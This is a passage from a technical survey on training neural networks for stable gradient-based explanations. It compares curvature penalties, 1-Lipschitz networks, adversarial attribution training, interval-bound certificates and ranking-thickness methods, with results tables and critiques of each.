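where f is the training loss and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a small move of length δ, the gradient changes by about C·δ as a fraction of its own length, at most. If C is 25, for example, a move of 0.01 changes the gradient by up to about 25%. Multiplying f by a constant barely changes C, but rescaling the inputs still does.

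They use the loss because the logits are partly arbitrary. Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes all of their gradients but none of the probabilities.

One approach reduces a network's curvature layer by layer. Its activation is a centred softplus, (1/β)·log((1 + e^(βx))/2), which is zero at x = 0 for every β. Ordinary softplus equals 0.69/β there, which becomes very large for small β and accumulates across layers. As β approaches zero, the centred version approaches the line x/2. Each layer learns its own β, and the training loss penalises the sum of these values.

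The layers also must not stretch their inputs too much, because stretching magnifies the curvature of later activations. Srinivas and colleagues divide the weights of each convolutional and fully connected layer by the layer's spectral norm, which makes its Lipschitz constant 1. Batch normalisation divides each channel by its standard deviation. When they limited its Lipschitz constant to 1 as well, training diverged or failed to start, so they let each batch normalisation layer learn a limit γ of at least 1 and added the sum of log γ to the penalty.

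They compared the following networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. All are versions of the same architecture, ResNet-18.

| Training | Gradient length | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.3% | 160 |
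| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2% | 270 |
| Low-curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3% | 350 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 76.5% | 500 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0% | 500 |

Low-curvature training alone did no better than Dombrowski and colleagues' simpler method, softplus with weight decay, and took 60% longer. Combining low-curvature training with a gradient penalty gave the best result, cutting the normalised curvature by a factor of about 11 with almost no loss of accuracy. The main comparison doesn't include softplus and weight decay combined with a gradient penalty, which might have done as well.

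When Srinivas and colleagues added random noise to the images, the gradients of the combined network changed about a tenth as much as those of the standard network. But the noise was weak. Its length was at most 0.1, which is less than half a grey level per colour value if pixels run from 0 to 1.

Low curvature made predictions only slightly more robust. Under an attack of length 0.1, accuracy was 37.6% for the standard network, 39.7% for the low-curvature network and 61.1% for the network with only a gradient penalty. This is further evidence that stable gradients and robust predictions are separate properties.

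They also found that the gradient and the Hessian of the loss were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, whereas the normalised curvature was about the same on both. This is probably because the network is almost certain about its training images, which makes the loss nearly flat around them. A low Hessian norm on training images may therefore be weak evidence of a low norm on new ones.

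### Building a 1-Lipschitz network

The usual way to build a 1-Lipschitz network is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz, since the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants.

This product can greatly overestimate the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. For ten such pairs in a row, the product is more than a million and the true constant is still 1. The product is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most.

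Even when every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the constant of the whole network can be much smaller. For example, if one layer shrinks the second feature to a tenth of its size and the next layer does the same to the first feature, both features end up at a tenth of their size. The network is then much flatter than the constraint requires and may be too flat to separate the classes.

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, avoid this by making the weight matrices close to orthogonal, so that they preserve lengths instead of merely not increasing them. They use Björck's algorithm, which in its basic form replaces each singular value s of the matrix (the factor by which it stretches one direction) with s(3 − s²)/2. Repeating this from 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. They also replace ReLU, which sets negative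 values to zero, with GroupSort2, which sorts its inputs in pairs and so keeps all of them.

The networks have a special loss as well. For two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, it is

(average of f over class −1) − (average of f over class 1) + λ·(average of max(0, m − y·f)).

The first two terms push the outputs for the two classes as far apart as the 1-Lipschitz constraint allows. This is equivalent to an optimal transport problem, in which all the examples of one class must be moved onto those of the other over the least total distance. The last term penalises examples on the wrong side of the decision boundary or within a margin m of it.

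Serrurier and colleagues prove that, for the best possible f, the gradient at an image points along the line between that image and its pair in the transport plan. If the classes are far enough apart, moving an image a distance of |f(x)| along this line takes it exactly to the decision boundary. The gradient therefore shows which pixels to change to turn the image into one of the other class. The proof applies to the ideal f, which a trained network only approximates.

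### How fast the gradient of a 1-Lipschitz network can change

Two gradients of a 1-Lipschitz network can differ by at most 2, but the constraint doesn't limit how quickly the gradient can change. For example, a network with GroupSort2 activations can compute |x| as the larger of x and −x, and the gradient of |x| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

Wang and colleagues state that the local Lipschitz constant of the gradient is proportional to that of the network. Their proof has the same gap as the bounds from Simpson and colleagues, because it divides 2L by a distance that can be arbitrarily small.

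The optimal transport loss makes kinks hard to avoid. In the ideal solution, the gradient has length 1 almost everywhere on the data. A function whose gradient has length 1 everywhere and never jumps must be linear, so a classifier with a curved decision boundary can keep this length everywhere only if its gradient jumps somewhere. For example, f(x) = ‖x‖ − 1 separates the inside of a circle from the outside. Its gradient has length 1 and points away from the centre, where it jumps. At a distance r from the centre, the curvature is 1/r, so explanations are stable far from the kink and unstable close to it.

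For removal-based attributions with a fixed baseline, the constraint provides a certificate, because L is at most 1 in the bound from Lin and colleagues.

### Saliency maps and agreement with people

Serrurier and colleagues compared these networks with standard ones on four image datasets. Their saliency maps show the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel. The table gives the rank correlation between the saliency maps of nearby inputs, calculated from their stability scores.

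| Dataset | Correlation, 1-Lipschitz | Correlation, standard | Accuracy, 1-Lipschitz | Accuracy, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.41 | 0.09 | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| CelebA (mustache) | 0.49 | 0.23 | about 76% | about 97% |
| Cats and dogs | 0.42 | 0.31 | 96% | 98% |
| ImageNet | 0.40 | 0.26 | 67% | 75% |

The 1-Lipschitz networks had more stable saliency maps on every dataset, but a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 is still low. Doubling the number of parameters raised ImageNet accuracy to 70%. The 1-Lipschitz networks took three to six times as long to train as standard networks, but about the same time to compute a prediction.

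The CelebA comparison involves two very different classifiers. Both were meant to detect mustaches, which only 4% of the faces have. The standard network detected 47% of the mustaches and wrongly reported one on 1% of the other faces. The 1-Lipschitz network detected 86% but wrongly reported one on 24% of the other faces. The accuracies in the table follow from these rates.

The 1-Lipschitz networks' saliency maps also did better on a faithfulness test, which removes groups of pixels and measures the correlation between their saliency scores and the drop in the network's output. On ImageNet, with the removed pixels replaced by random noise, the correlation was 0.240 for the 1-Lipschitz network and 0.004 for the standard network.

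Serrurier and colleagues also argue that SmoothGrad is unnecessary for these networks because it gives almost the same result as the plain gradient, but their ImageNet figures don't support this. The distance between the two maps was only 14% smaller than for the standard network, and SmoothGrad scored 0.001 on the faithfulness test, where the plain saliency map scored 0.240. Part of the difference may arise because the saliency map uses absolute values and their SmoothGrad does not.

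The researchers measured agreement with people using ClickMe, a dataset in which people marked the important parts of about 200,000 ImageNet images. The 1-Lipschitz network's saliency maps matched the human maps better than those of more than 100 other networks, including one trained specifically to agree with people. The researchers suggest that 1-Lipschitz networks rely less on misleading cues such as the background. But agreement with people doesn't establish this, since a heatmap can highlight a dog even if the network also uses the grass around it.

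### Consistency between retrained networks

In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations stay the same when the training data changes. They divided the data into five parts and trained five networks, each without one of the parts. They compared the explanations that pairs of networks gave for the same image. The explanations should be similar if both networks classify the image correctly, and different if only one does. The consistency score measures how well a single threshold on the distance between explanations separates these two cases, with 1 for perfect separation.

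The scores below are for CIFAR-10, where all the networks had accuracies between 74% and 82%. RISE is a removal-based method, while Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ build a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer.

| Method | ResNet-18 | 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
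| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

These scores measure a different kind of stability from a Lipschitz constant. For example, five networks that all learn the function |x| agree on the explanation at every input, but that explanation still jumps at zero.

The published formula also makes the score very sensitive to outliers. It computes the share of pairs below the threshold in which both networks are correct, instead of the share of pairs with both networks correct that fall below the threshold. If both networks are correct in 80% of the pairs, but only one is correct in the pair with the largest distance, the score is at least about 0.8, whatever the other distances are. If the code follows the formula, a single pair could therefore account for a high score.

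### What else could make the heatmaps cleaner

Making a network 1-Lipschitz doesn't by itself make its heatmaps cleaner. Dividing a ReLU network's logits by their largest Lipschitz constant makes each logit 1-Lipschitz, but the network's decisions stay the same and its heatmaps change only in scale. The constraint improves heatmaps only when it is applied during training, with a loss that is low only if the outputs reach a certain size. Adding a faint pattern of norm 0.1 to the input can then change the output by at most 0.1, so the network has to rely on larger differences between the classes, which are probably easier for people to recognise.

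The networks that Serrurier and colleagues compared differ in weight constraint, activation, normalisation, pooling and loss, any of which could affect the heatmaps. For ImageNet, Serrurier and colleagues used a pretrained standard network from a software library, so the training procedure differed too. Training the same 1-Lipschitz network with the usual cross-entropy loss would show how much the optimal transport loss contributes.

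Some indirect evidence suggests that the loss isn't the whole explanation. According to Serrurier and colleagues, the 1-Lipschitz networks that Fel and colleagues tested did not use the optimal transport loss, yet most of their consistency scores improved. On ImageNet, where agreement with people was high, changing an image along the gradient gave less convincing pictures of the other class than on the smaller datasets. Serrurier and colleagues suggest that a transport plan may be hard to define for every pair among 1,000 classes.

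### Combining bounded layers with smooth activations

A network with bounded layers and smooth activations would also have a certificate for its gradient attributions. Suppose a network without skip connections has n layers of softplus units, and every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1. Each softplus layer then adds at most β/4 to the curvature of a logit, and no other layer magnifies it, so the Lipschitz constant of the gradient is at most nβ/4. For 18 layers and β = 10, the bound is 45.

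The gradients of such a network can never differ by more than 2, so a constant of 45 gives a tighter bound only for input changes smaller than 2/45, or about 0.04. With β = 1, the constant is 4.5 and the range extends to about 0.4, but the activations are closer to linear, which may reduce accuracy. The low-curvature networks of Srinivas and colleagues are close to this design, but their batch normalisation layers can still stretch the input, and the bound grows with the product of those stretches.

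## Training against the largest change in attribution

Curvature penalties and bounded layers make a network smoother in general, but an attacker needs only one nearby input where the attribution changes a lot. Min-max training looks for that input during training. For each training example x, it searches for the input x′ within a distance ε whose attribution differs most from that of x, and then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. With a classification loss ℓ and a measure D of how far apart two attributions are, training minimises

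ℓ(x) + λ·max D(φ(x′), φ(x)), where the maximum covers all x′ within ε of x.

The idea comes from adversarial training, which searches for the nearby input with the highest classification loss. Like max-sensitivity, the penalty still allows small jumps in the attribution.

### Robust Attribution Regularization

The earliest version, from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, doesn't compare two heatmaps directly. It applies Integrated Gradients to the classification loss, with x itself as the baseline. Feature i then receives the score

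IGᵢ(x, x′) = (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) × (average of ∂ℓ/∂xᵢ on the straight line from x to x′).

As usual, the scores add up to the change in the output, here ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x). If we penalise this sum with λ = 1, the objective becomes

ℓ(x) + max(ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)) = max ℓ(x′),

which is ordinary adversarial training.

Large changes can cancel in a sum. If one feature contributes +3 to the change in the loss and another contributes −3, the sum is 0, but the absolute values add up to 6. Chen and colleagues therefore penalise the absolute values in an objective they call IG-NORM. A second objective, IG-SUM-NORM, adds the same penalty to adversarial training.

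Cancellation matters only if the loss is curved near x. If the loss is linear there, the search can reverse the second feature's move, turning −3 into +3, so the largest value is 6 with either penalty. But if moving the second feature in either direction lowers the loss by 3, the largest sum is 3, while the largest absolute total is still 6. Chen and colleagues prove that the two penalties are equivalent for one-layer models such as logistic regression.

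The absolute total depends more on the size of the gradient than on how much the gradient changes. For a linear loss with weights w, the gradient is the same everywhere, but the total can still reach ε times the sum of the absolute weights when each feature can move by ε. If we approximate the average gradient by the gradient at x, the penalty becomes a gradient penalty.

The penalty can also be small even when the heatmap that users see, which is computed from a fixed baseline, changes a lot. With the earlier example ReLU(x₁ − x₂) as the loss, moving the input from (1, 0.99) to (1, 1.01) changes the ordinary scores from (1, −0.99) to (0, 0), but the scores computed from one input to the other are only (0, −0.01). This happens because the ordinary scores depend on gradients along the whole path from the baseline, while the penalty uses only gradients near x.

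### Stability and accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Flower (photographs of 17 kinds of flower). They attacked the Integrated Gradients heatmaps of correctly classified test images using Ghorbani and colleagues' method. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered images and the top-k overlap after the attack, where k is 1,000 for Flower and 100 for the other datasets.

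| Dataset | Overlap, ordinary training | Overlap, adversarial training | Overlap, IG-SUM-NORM | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy, IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.6% | 62.6% | 72.5% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.0% | 46.1% | 72.1% | 90.9% | 85.7% | 85.4% |
| GTSRB | 54.2% | 68.9% | 74.0% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| Flower | 8.1% | 55.9% | 66.3% | 86.8% | 83.8% | 82.4% |

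IG-SUM-NORM gave the most stable heatmaps on all four datasets, but adversarial training alone achieved more than half of the improvement on every dataset except Fashion-MNIST. It also accounted for most of the lost accuracy on every dataset except GTSRB. The Flower test set has only 136 images, so the drop in accuracy from 86.8% to 82.4% is a difference of six images.

The MNIST result for IG-NORM depends heavily on how many points are used to approximate the average along the line in Integrated Gradients. Chen and colleagues tried 10 to 100 points when updating the weights. The overlap varied between 59.7% and 71.4% with no clear trend, and they chose 50 points because this gave the best result. With 100 points, which should give the most accurate approximation, the overlap was lower than with adversarial training.

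Training also left the penalty far from its minimum. On MNIST, the classification loss ended at about 1 and the absolute total at 10 to 20. Deeper networks were harder to train, which Chen and colleagues link to the second derivatives the method needs.

### Other objectives

*FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) generalises the min-max form to any differentiable attribution method and any differentiable distance measure. The target can be the network's own attribution at x or an explanation supplied by a person. The paper's AAT method penalises low correlation between the ordinary Integrated Gradients heatmaps of x and x′, so it acts on the explanation that users see. AdvAAT combines this penalty with adversarial training.

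On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, AAT raised the overlap of the top 300 features under attack from 8% to 91%, while accuracy fell only from 89.1% to 88.4%. An attack on the predictions still reduced accuracy to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell much further with AAT, from 89.9% to 73.7%.

*Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020) adds two penalties to adversarial training. One concentrates the attribution for the correct class on a few pixels and spreads out the attribution for the most likely wrong class. The other penalises changes in a pixel's attribution score, weighting the change by the original score when the two have the same sign. An increase in an important pixel's score is therefore penalised more than the same increase in an unimportant one's.

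These penalties gave a higher overlap than IG-SUM-NORM on both MNIST (81.0% versus 72.5%) and Flower (69.5% versus 66.3%), with slightly higher accuracy. However, Sarkar and colleagues assume that the scores from x to x′ equal the difference between the two ordinary attributions. In the ReLU example above, that difference is (−1, 0.99), while the scores from x to x′ are (0, −0.01), so the two agree only in their sum.

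*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids second derivatives by training on predictions instead of attributions. The method moves each training example a random distance at right angles to its explanation and trains the network to give the same output. This flattens the surfaces of equal output, so the gradient's direction should change less. On Fashion-MNIST, the rank correlation between attributions before and after the strongest untargeted attack was 0.69, compared with 0.54 for a method that uses softplus.

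### Why direction can be a better target than distance

Two attributions can be equally far from the original even if only one of them changes the ranking of the features. If the original scores are (3, 2), both (4.5, 3) and (2, 3.5) are at a Euclidean distance of 1.8. The scores (4.5, 3) are the original scores multiplied by 1.5, so a heatmap scaled to its own maximum would look the same. In (2, 3.5), the second feature has become the more important one. The cosine similarity to the original, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors, is 1 for (4.5, 3) and 0.89 for (2, 3.5).

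A network can also reduce a distance penalty by shrinking its gradients. In *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, Joo, Jeong and colleagues give an example in which a change to the training loss brought two neighbouring gradients closer together mainly by making them shorter, though they still pointed in very different directions. Shrinking the gradients doesn't reduce a cosine penalty, which ignores length.

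Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, penalise 1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)), where φ is Integrated Gradients. They prove that a higher cosine similarity implies a higher expected rank correlation, but only for non-negative scores and only if a particular sequence of swaps and reductions turns one attribution into the other. The two measures can disagree in individual cases, which is one reason to train on the ranking itself. For example, the scores (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99995 but opposite rankings.

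Wang and Kong save time by reusing the altered images that adversarial training has already produced to attack the predictions, instead of searching for the largest change in attribution. Adding their penalty to TRADES raised the top-k overlap from 36% to 56% on MNIST, from 57% to 81% on Fashion-MNIST and from 78% to 80% on CIFAR-10. But adding it to standard adversarial training on MNIST lowered the overlap from 34.4% to 33.4%.

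Joo and colleagues combine a cosine penalty with a distance penalty and compare x with a single random neighbour at each step. They keep the distance penalty because a cosine penalty doesn't control the gradient's length. If the gradient becomes very short near the edge of the region covered in training, its direction can reverse just outside it.

The table shows their results for ResNet-18. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradients at randomly perturbed copies of it. ImageNet-100 contains 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

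| Training | CIFAR-10 similarity | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet-100 similarity | ImageNet-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.72 | 94.0% | 0.79 | 79.0% |
| Hessian penalty | 0.86 | 93.3% | 0.83 | 78.9% |
| Distance penalty | 0.91 | 93.3% | 0.91 | 78.0% |
| Distance and cosine penalties | 0.93 | 93.0% | 0.94 | 78.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the distance penalty, so the cosine term helped less than one might expect from the argument about direction. All these networks use softplus with β = 3, which probably made their gradients more stable to begin with. When the cosine penalty was too strong, the heatmaps highlighted edges for every input. Such heatmaps are very stable, but they provide little information about how the network classifies an image.

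### A search can only give a lower bound

Finding the true maximum in a min-max objective is generally infeasible, so training uses the worst input that the search finds. The tests under attack also rely on searches, so they give only lower bounds, as do the estimates of the local Lipschitz constant, and a stronger attack may find a larger change. Tang and colleagues similarly point out that, for predictions, training against the most harmful input may leave harmful inputs in other directions.

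Ivankay and colleagues used only seven search steps in training and testing. With AdvAAT, the overlap on MNIST was 77%. When Wang and Kong trained another network with the same objective and attacked it with 200 steps, the overlap was 52%. For IG-SUM-NORM, they measured 42%, compared with the original 72.5%. The stronger attack may explain some of these differences, but not necessarily all of them, because Wang and Kong used a different network. With ordinary training, its overlap was only 32%, compared with 43% to 47% in the earlier studies.

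A network may also appear stable only because the search for an attack failed for numerical reasons. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant inside each linear piece, so Ivankay and colleagues used the second derivative of softplus in the search. For the same MNIST network, the measured overlap varied considerably with the softplus parameter β, and at extreme values of β the search no longer found good attacks.

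### An upper bound from intervals

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, compute an upper bound by replacing each number in the network's calculations with an interval that contains all its possible values. The forward pass starts with the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε for each feature and produces an interval for every neuron. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, then uses these intervals to produce an interval for the derivative with respect to each feature.

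For example, take a network with one input and two ReLU neurons,

S(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x).

Let a₁ and a₂ be the derivatives of the two ReLUs, each 1 if its neuron is active and 0 if not. By the chain rule, the gradient is 3a₁ + 2a₂. Suppose x = 0.05 and an attacker can change it by up to 0.1.

1. In the forward pass, x lies between −0.05 and 0.15. The first neuron's input has the same interval, and the second's runs from −0.15 to 0.05.
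2. Both intervals contain zero, so either neuron could be active or inactive, and a₁ and a₂ each lie between 0 and 1.
3. In the backward pass, 3a₁ + 2a₂ therefore lies between 0 and 5.

The gradient is 3 when x is positive and 2 when x is negative, so the largest change is 1. A search that never crosses zero would find a change of 0, while the interval method gives an upper bound of 5. The bound is loose because the method treats the neurons as independent and allows both to be active or inactive together, even though exactly one is active on either side of zero.

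If the attacker can change x by only 0.04, x stays between 0.01 and 0.09. The first neuron is then always active and the second always inactive, so the interval for the gradient contains only 3. This certifies that no allowed change to the input can change the explanation.

In networks with more layers, the backward pass also multiplies intervals together. Wicker and colleagues use a formula that encloses every possible product and is easy to differentiate. Computing the bound takes about as long as four forward passes. By comparison, Chen and colleagues' search on MNIST took 40 steps per image and computed gradients at 10 points in each step.

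Training adds the total width of the gradient intervals to the classification loss. If the width is zero, the network is linear throughout the region around x. In the example, training could reduce the width by moving the kink away from x or by shrinking the weights 3 and 2, so this penalty again partly rewards smaller outputs.

The same calculation works for changes to the network's weights if each weight also becomes an interval. It can then certify explanations against an attacker who slightly alters the model.

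### Certificates on six datasets

Wicker and colleagues trained networks on two financial datasets, MNIST and three sets of small medical images. The table gives the reported loss of accuracy compared with ordinary training.

| Dataset | Task | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | None |
| German Credit | Good or bad credit rating | None |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | About 2% for every 0.01 added to the training radius |
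| PneumoniaMNIST | Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 3% |
| DermaMNIST | Skin conditions | 5% |
| BloodMNIST | Blood disorders | 20% |

Training against the largest change in attribution was the only training method in the main comparisons that led to a substantial number of certificates. On BloodMNIST, the share of certified test images rose from 0% to 73%. For the medical images, Wicker and colleagues trained with a radius of 0.01 and tested with 0.025, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They also obtained certificates for changes of up to 2.5% in each weight.

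The two kinds of bound can be far apart. On PneumoniaMNIST, the attacks rarely succeeded against the network with ordinary training, but the interval method couldn't certify its explanations. The network may have been stable, or the attacks may have been too weak.

Most of the certificates rule out only particular manipulations, so they don't cover every large change in attribution. On the financial datasets, an attack succeeded if it put gender among the five most important features. For images, the attacker tried to make the explanation match one of 20 targets, each a small square near a corner. The fully connected MNIST network could be certified against these targets for every possible image, but its explanations could still change in other ways.

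For MNIST, Wicker and colleagues also bounded arbitrary changes in the gradient relative to its original length. They counted an attack as successful if this ratio exceeded 2, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. The threshold is lenient because every score in an explanation can change sign without the ratio exceeding 2.

In another comparison, with smaller perturbations, a simple penalty on the squared length of the gradient gave the second-best certificates. This is plausible because smaller weights lead to both narrower intervals and shorter gradients.

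All the networks were small. The financial data networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the convolutional network for images had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a layer of 100 neurons. Wicker and colleagues say the method can handle convolutional networks with over half a million parameters, but that for networks as large as VGG-16 the intervals become too wide to prove anything useful. The method also doesn't support pooling or batch normalisation, which most image classifiers use. Exact methods would give tighter bounds, but their computing time grows exponentially, and certificates based on averaging over random noise apply to a smoothed explanation instead of the raw gradient.

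## Keeping the most important features in the same order

People rarely read a whole attribution. A lender might give an applicant the two main reasons for a refusal, and a doctor might look only at the brightest part of a heatmap. A penalty on the distance between attributions treats all features alike, so a network can keep that distance small even if the top few features change.

Suppose a lender reports the two highest-scored features, and compare two perturbed attributions with the original.

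| Feature | Original | Perturbed A | Perturbed B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 42 | 38 | 70 |
| Debts | 41 | 37 | 50 |
| Years at address | 39 | 43 | 40 |
| Age | 38 | 42 | 20 |

A is much closer to the original than B, at a distance of 8 compared with 34.5. But A replaces both of the reported reasons, while B keeps all four features in the same order. Cosine similarity doesn't reflect this either, since it is also higher for A (0.995) than for B (0.94).

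### Overlap and rank correlation as targets

The top-2 overlap with the original is 0% for A and 100% for B. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. It is −0.33 for A, where two of the six pairs keep their order and four reverse it, and 1 for B. Wang and Kong found a similar mismatch between distance and rank correlation in real heatmaps.

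Training can't optimise either measure directly because their derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so they stay constant until two features swap places and then jump. Rank correlation also depends mostly on pairs of less important features. An image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs, and only 12% of them compare one of the top 50 pixels with a pixel outside the top 50.

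### Ranking thickness

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, train on the gaps between scores instead. Their method is called R2ET, for Robust Ranking Explanation via Thickness. For a feature i in the top k and a feature j outside it, the gap is

h_ij(x) = φ_i(x) − φ_j(x).

The two features swap places when the gap becomes negative. Ranking thickness is the average gap along straight lines from x to nearby inputs x′:

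Θ_ij = average over x′ of ∫₀¹ h_ij(x + t(x′ − x)) dt.

The thickness of the whole top-k list is the average of Θ_ij over all such pairs. An earlier version of the paper, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), began with the share of the neighbourhood in which the order holds, but this share is as hard to optimise as overlap. The average gap is easier to optimise, but it can stay positive even if two features swap order in part of the neighbourhood. For example, if the gap is 2 in 90% of the neighbourhood and −1 in the other 10%, the average is 1.7.

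Computing the thickness requires many gradients, so R2ET uses an approximate lower bound:

Θ_ij ≥ h_ij(x) − (ε/2)·‖H_i(x) − H_j(x)‖.

Here ε is the largest allowed perturbation, and H_i is the row of the Hessian that describes how feature i's gradient score changes with the input. Near x, the gap can shrink by at most ‖H_i − H_j‖ per unit of distance, and points on the line from x to x′ are on average halfway along it. If the gap is 2, this rate is 10 and ε is 0.1, the bound is 2 − (10 × 0.1)/2 = 1.5. The derivation assumes that the rate is constant throughout the neighbourhood, so the bound can fail where the curvature changes.

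Training then minimises

classification loss − λ₁·(sum of the gaps) + λ₂·‖H(x)‖.

With λ₁ = 0, this is an ordinary Hessian penalty.

The sum of the gaps can grow even when the scores of the features most likely to swap stay just as close. In the original attribution above, the four gaps between the top two features and the other two add up to 12. Raising the score for income from 42 to 84 increases the sum to 96, but the gap between debts and years at address is still 2. A variant called R2ET-mm therefore uses only the k pairs with the narrowest gaps.

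### When the order cannot change

Chen and colleagues also prove a certificate. Features i and j keep their order under any perturbation δ with

‖δ‖ < h_ij(x) / max ‖H_i(x′) − H_j(x′)‖,

where the maximum covers all inputs x′ in the neighbourhood. If the gap is 2 and can shrink by at most 20 per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than 0.1 can reverse the order. A wider gap isn't always safer. A gap of 4 that can shrink by 80 per unit of distance is certified only up to 0.05. The certificate for the whole top-k list is the smallest of these ratios.

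Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the sum of the gaps but not the ratio, so R2ET partly rewards larger gradients. Training on the ratio itself would avoid this, but the 2022 version reports that it was unstable and hardly converged.

The certificate requires a maximum over the whole neighbourhood, but R2ET penalises the Hessian only at the training inputs. In a ReLU network, a gap can jump at a kink, in which case no finite maximum exists. The tested R2ET networks probably use ReLU, since softplus appears as a separate baseline. The theorem therefore probably doesn't certify these networks, though it helps explain why wide gaps and low curvature make rankings more stable.

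### Cost

The sum of the gaps is a weighted sum of the scores, and the difference between two nearby gradients is enough to estimate the Hessian norm. Chen and colleagues estimate that this requires two extra backward passes per training example. Computing the thickness directly, with 10 points along the path to each of 10 perturbed inputs, would take 200 backward passes. Adversarial training on attributions often uses 40 search steps per example, each with at least one backward pass.

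The experiments used a fast version of adversarial training that takes about as long as R2ET, so they don't show how R2ET compares with a full 40-step search.

### Results under attack

The experiments used a distance attack, which increases the distance between attributions, and a ranking attack, which narrows the gaps between the top k features and the rest. On ADHD, a dataset of brain networks, the distance attack left 81% of an ordinary network's top 50 features in place, while the ranking attack left only 46%. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks were almost equally strong, leaving 68% and 67% of the top features in place, so the choice of attack matters much more for some data than for others.

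The table shows the top-k overlap under the ranking attack, with k = 8 for the three tabular datasets on the left and k = 50 for the others. The MNIST task is to decide whether two digits, each a 3 or an 8, are the same.

| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 83.0% | 84.2% | 59.0% | 66.5% | 45.5% |
| Softplus | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.5% | 62.9% | 67.2% | 42.5% |
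| Hessian penalty | 87.1% | 78.4% | 82.6% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 58.2% |
| Fast adversarial training | 68.4% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 56.0% | 61.6% | 59.4% |
| R2ET, gaps only | 97.5% | 100.0% | 91.0% | 82.8% | 67.3% | 60.7% |
| R2ET | 92.1% | 80.4% | 92.0% | 85.7% | 75.0% | 71.6% |
| R2ET-mm | 87.8% | 75.1% | 82.1% | 85.3% | 78.0% | 58.8% |

On the two image datasets, R2ET and R2ET-mm do about as well as the Hessian penalty alone, so widening the gaps adds little there. On Adult and Bank, widening the gaps works better without the Hessian penalty. Adding the penalty on Bank lowers the overlap from 100% to 80.4%, which is worse than ordinary training. Combining the two clearly outperforms either one alone only on ADHD. R2ET had four variants in the full comparison, and the best one varied by dataset. The tabular figures look high partly because the lists are long relative to the number of features. COMPAS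 has only 16 features, so two random lists of eight would overlap by half on average.

Chen and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. They say that the AUC of every reported model was within about 0.02 of ordinary training. However, on ADHD, the dataset where R2ET has its largest advantage, another of their tables gives R2ET an AUC of 0.717, compared with 0.766 for ordinary training.

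R2ET trains on plain gradients, but it was also tested with other attribution methods. With Integrated Gradients, it raised the overlap from 82.8% to 90.4% on MNIST and from 56.9% to 65.8% on ADHD, but lowered it from 71.8% to 54.0% on Adult.

Thickness predicted how long an attack took better than the Hessian norm did. For R2ET on COMPAS, thickness had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of steps before the first swap, compared with 0.06 for the Hessian norm. But this thickness was measured along the path to attacked inputs, so it partly reflects how soon the attack succeeds. The correlation was only 0.31 for average thickness measured with random Gaussian noise.

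### Does training change which features the model uses?

A gradient score is the network's sensitivity to a feature, so training can't widen the gaps between scores without changing the model. In a linear model whose weights are the scores, moving the weights for debts and years at address from 41 and 39 to 45 and 35 makes the model rely more on debts. If income and savings are strongly correlated, a network could also stop using savings with little loss of accuracy. The explanation would then be more stable and still correct, but it would describe a different model.

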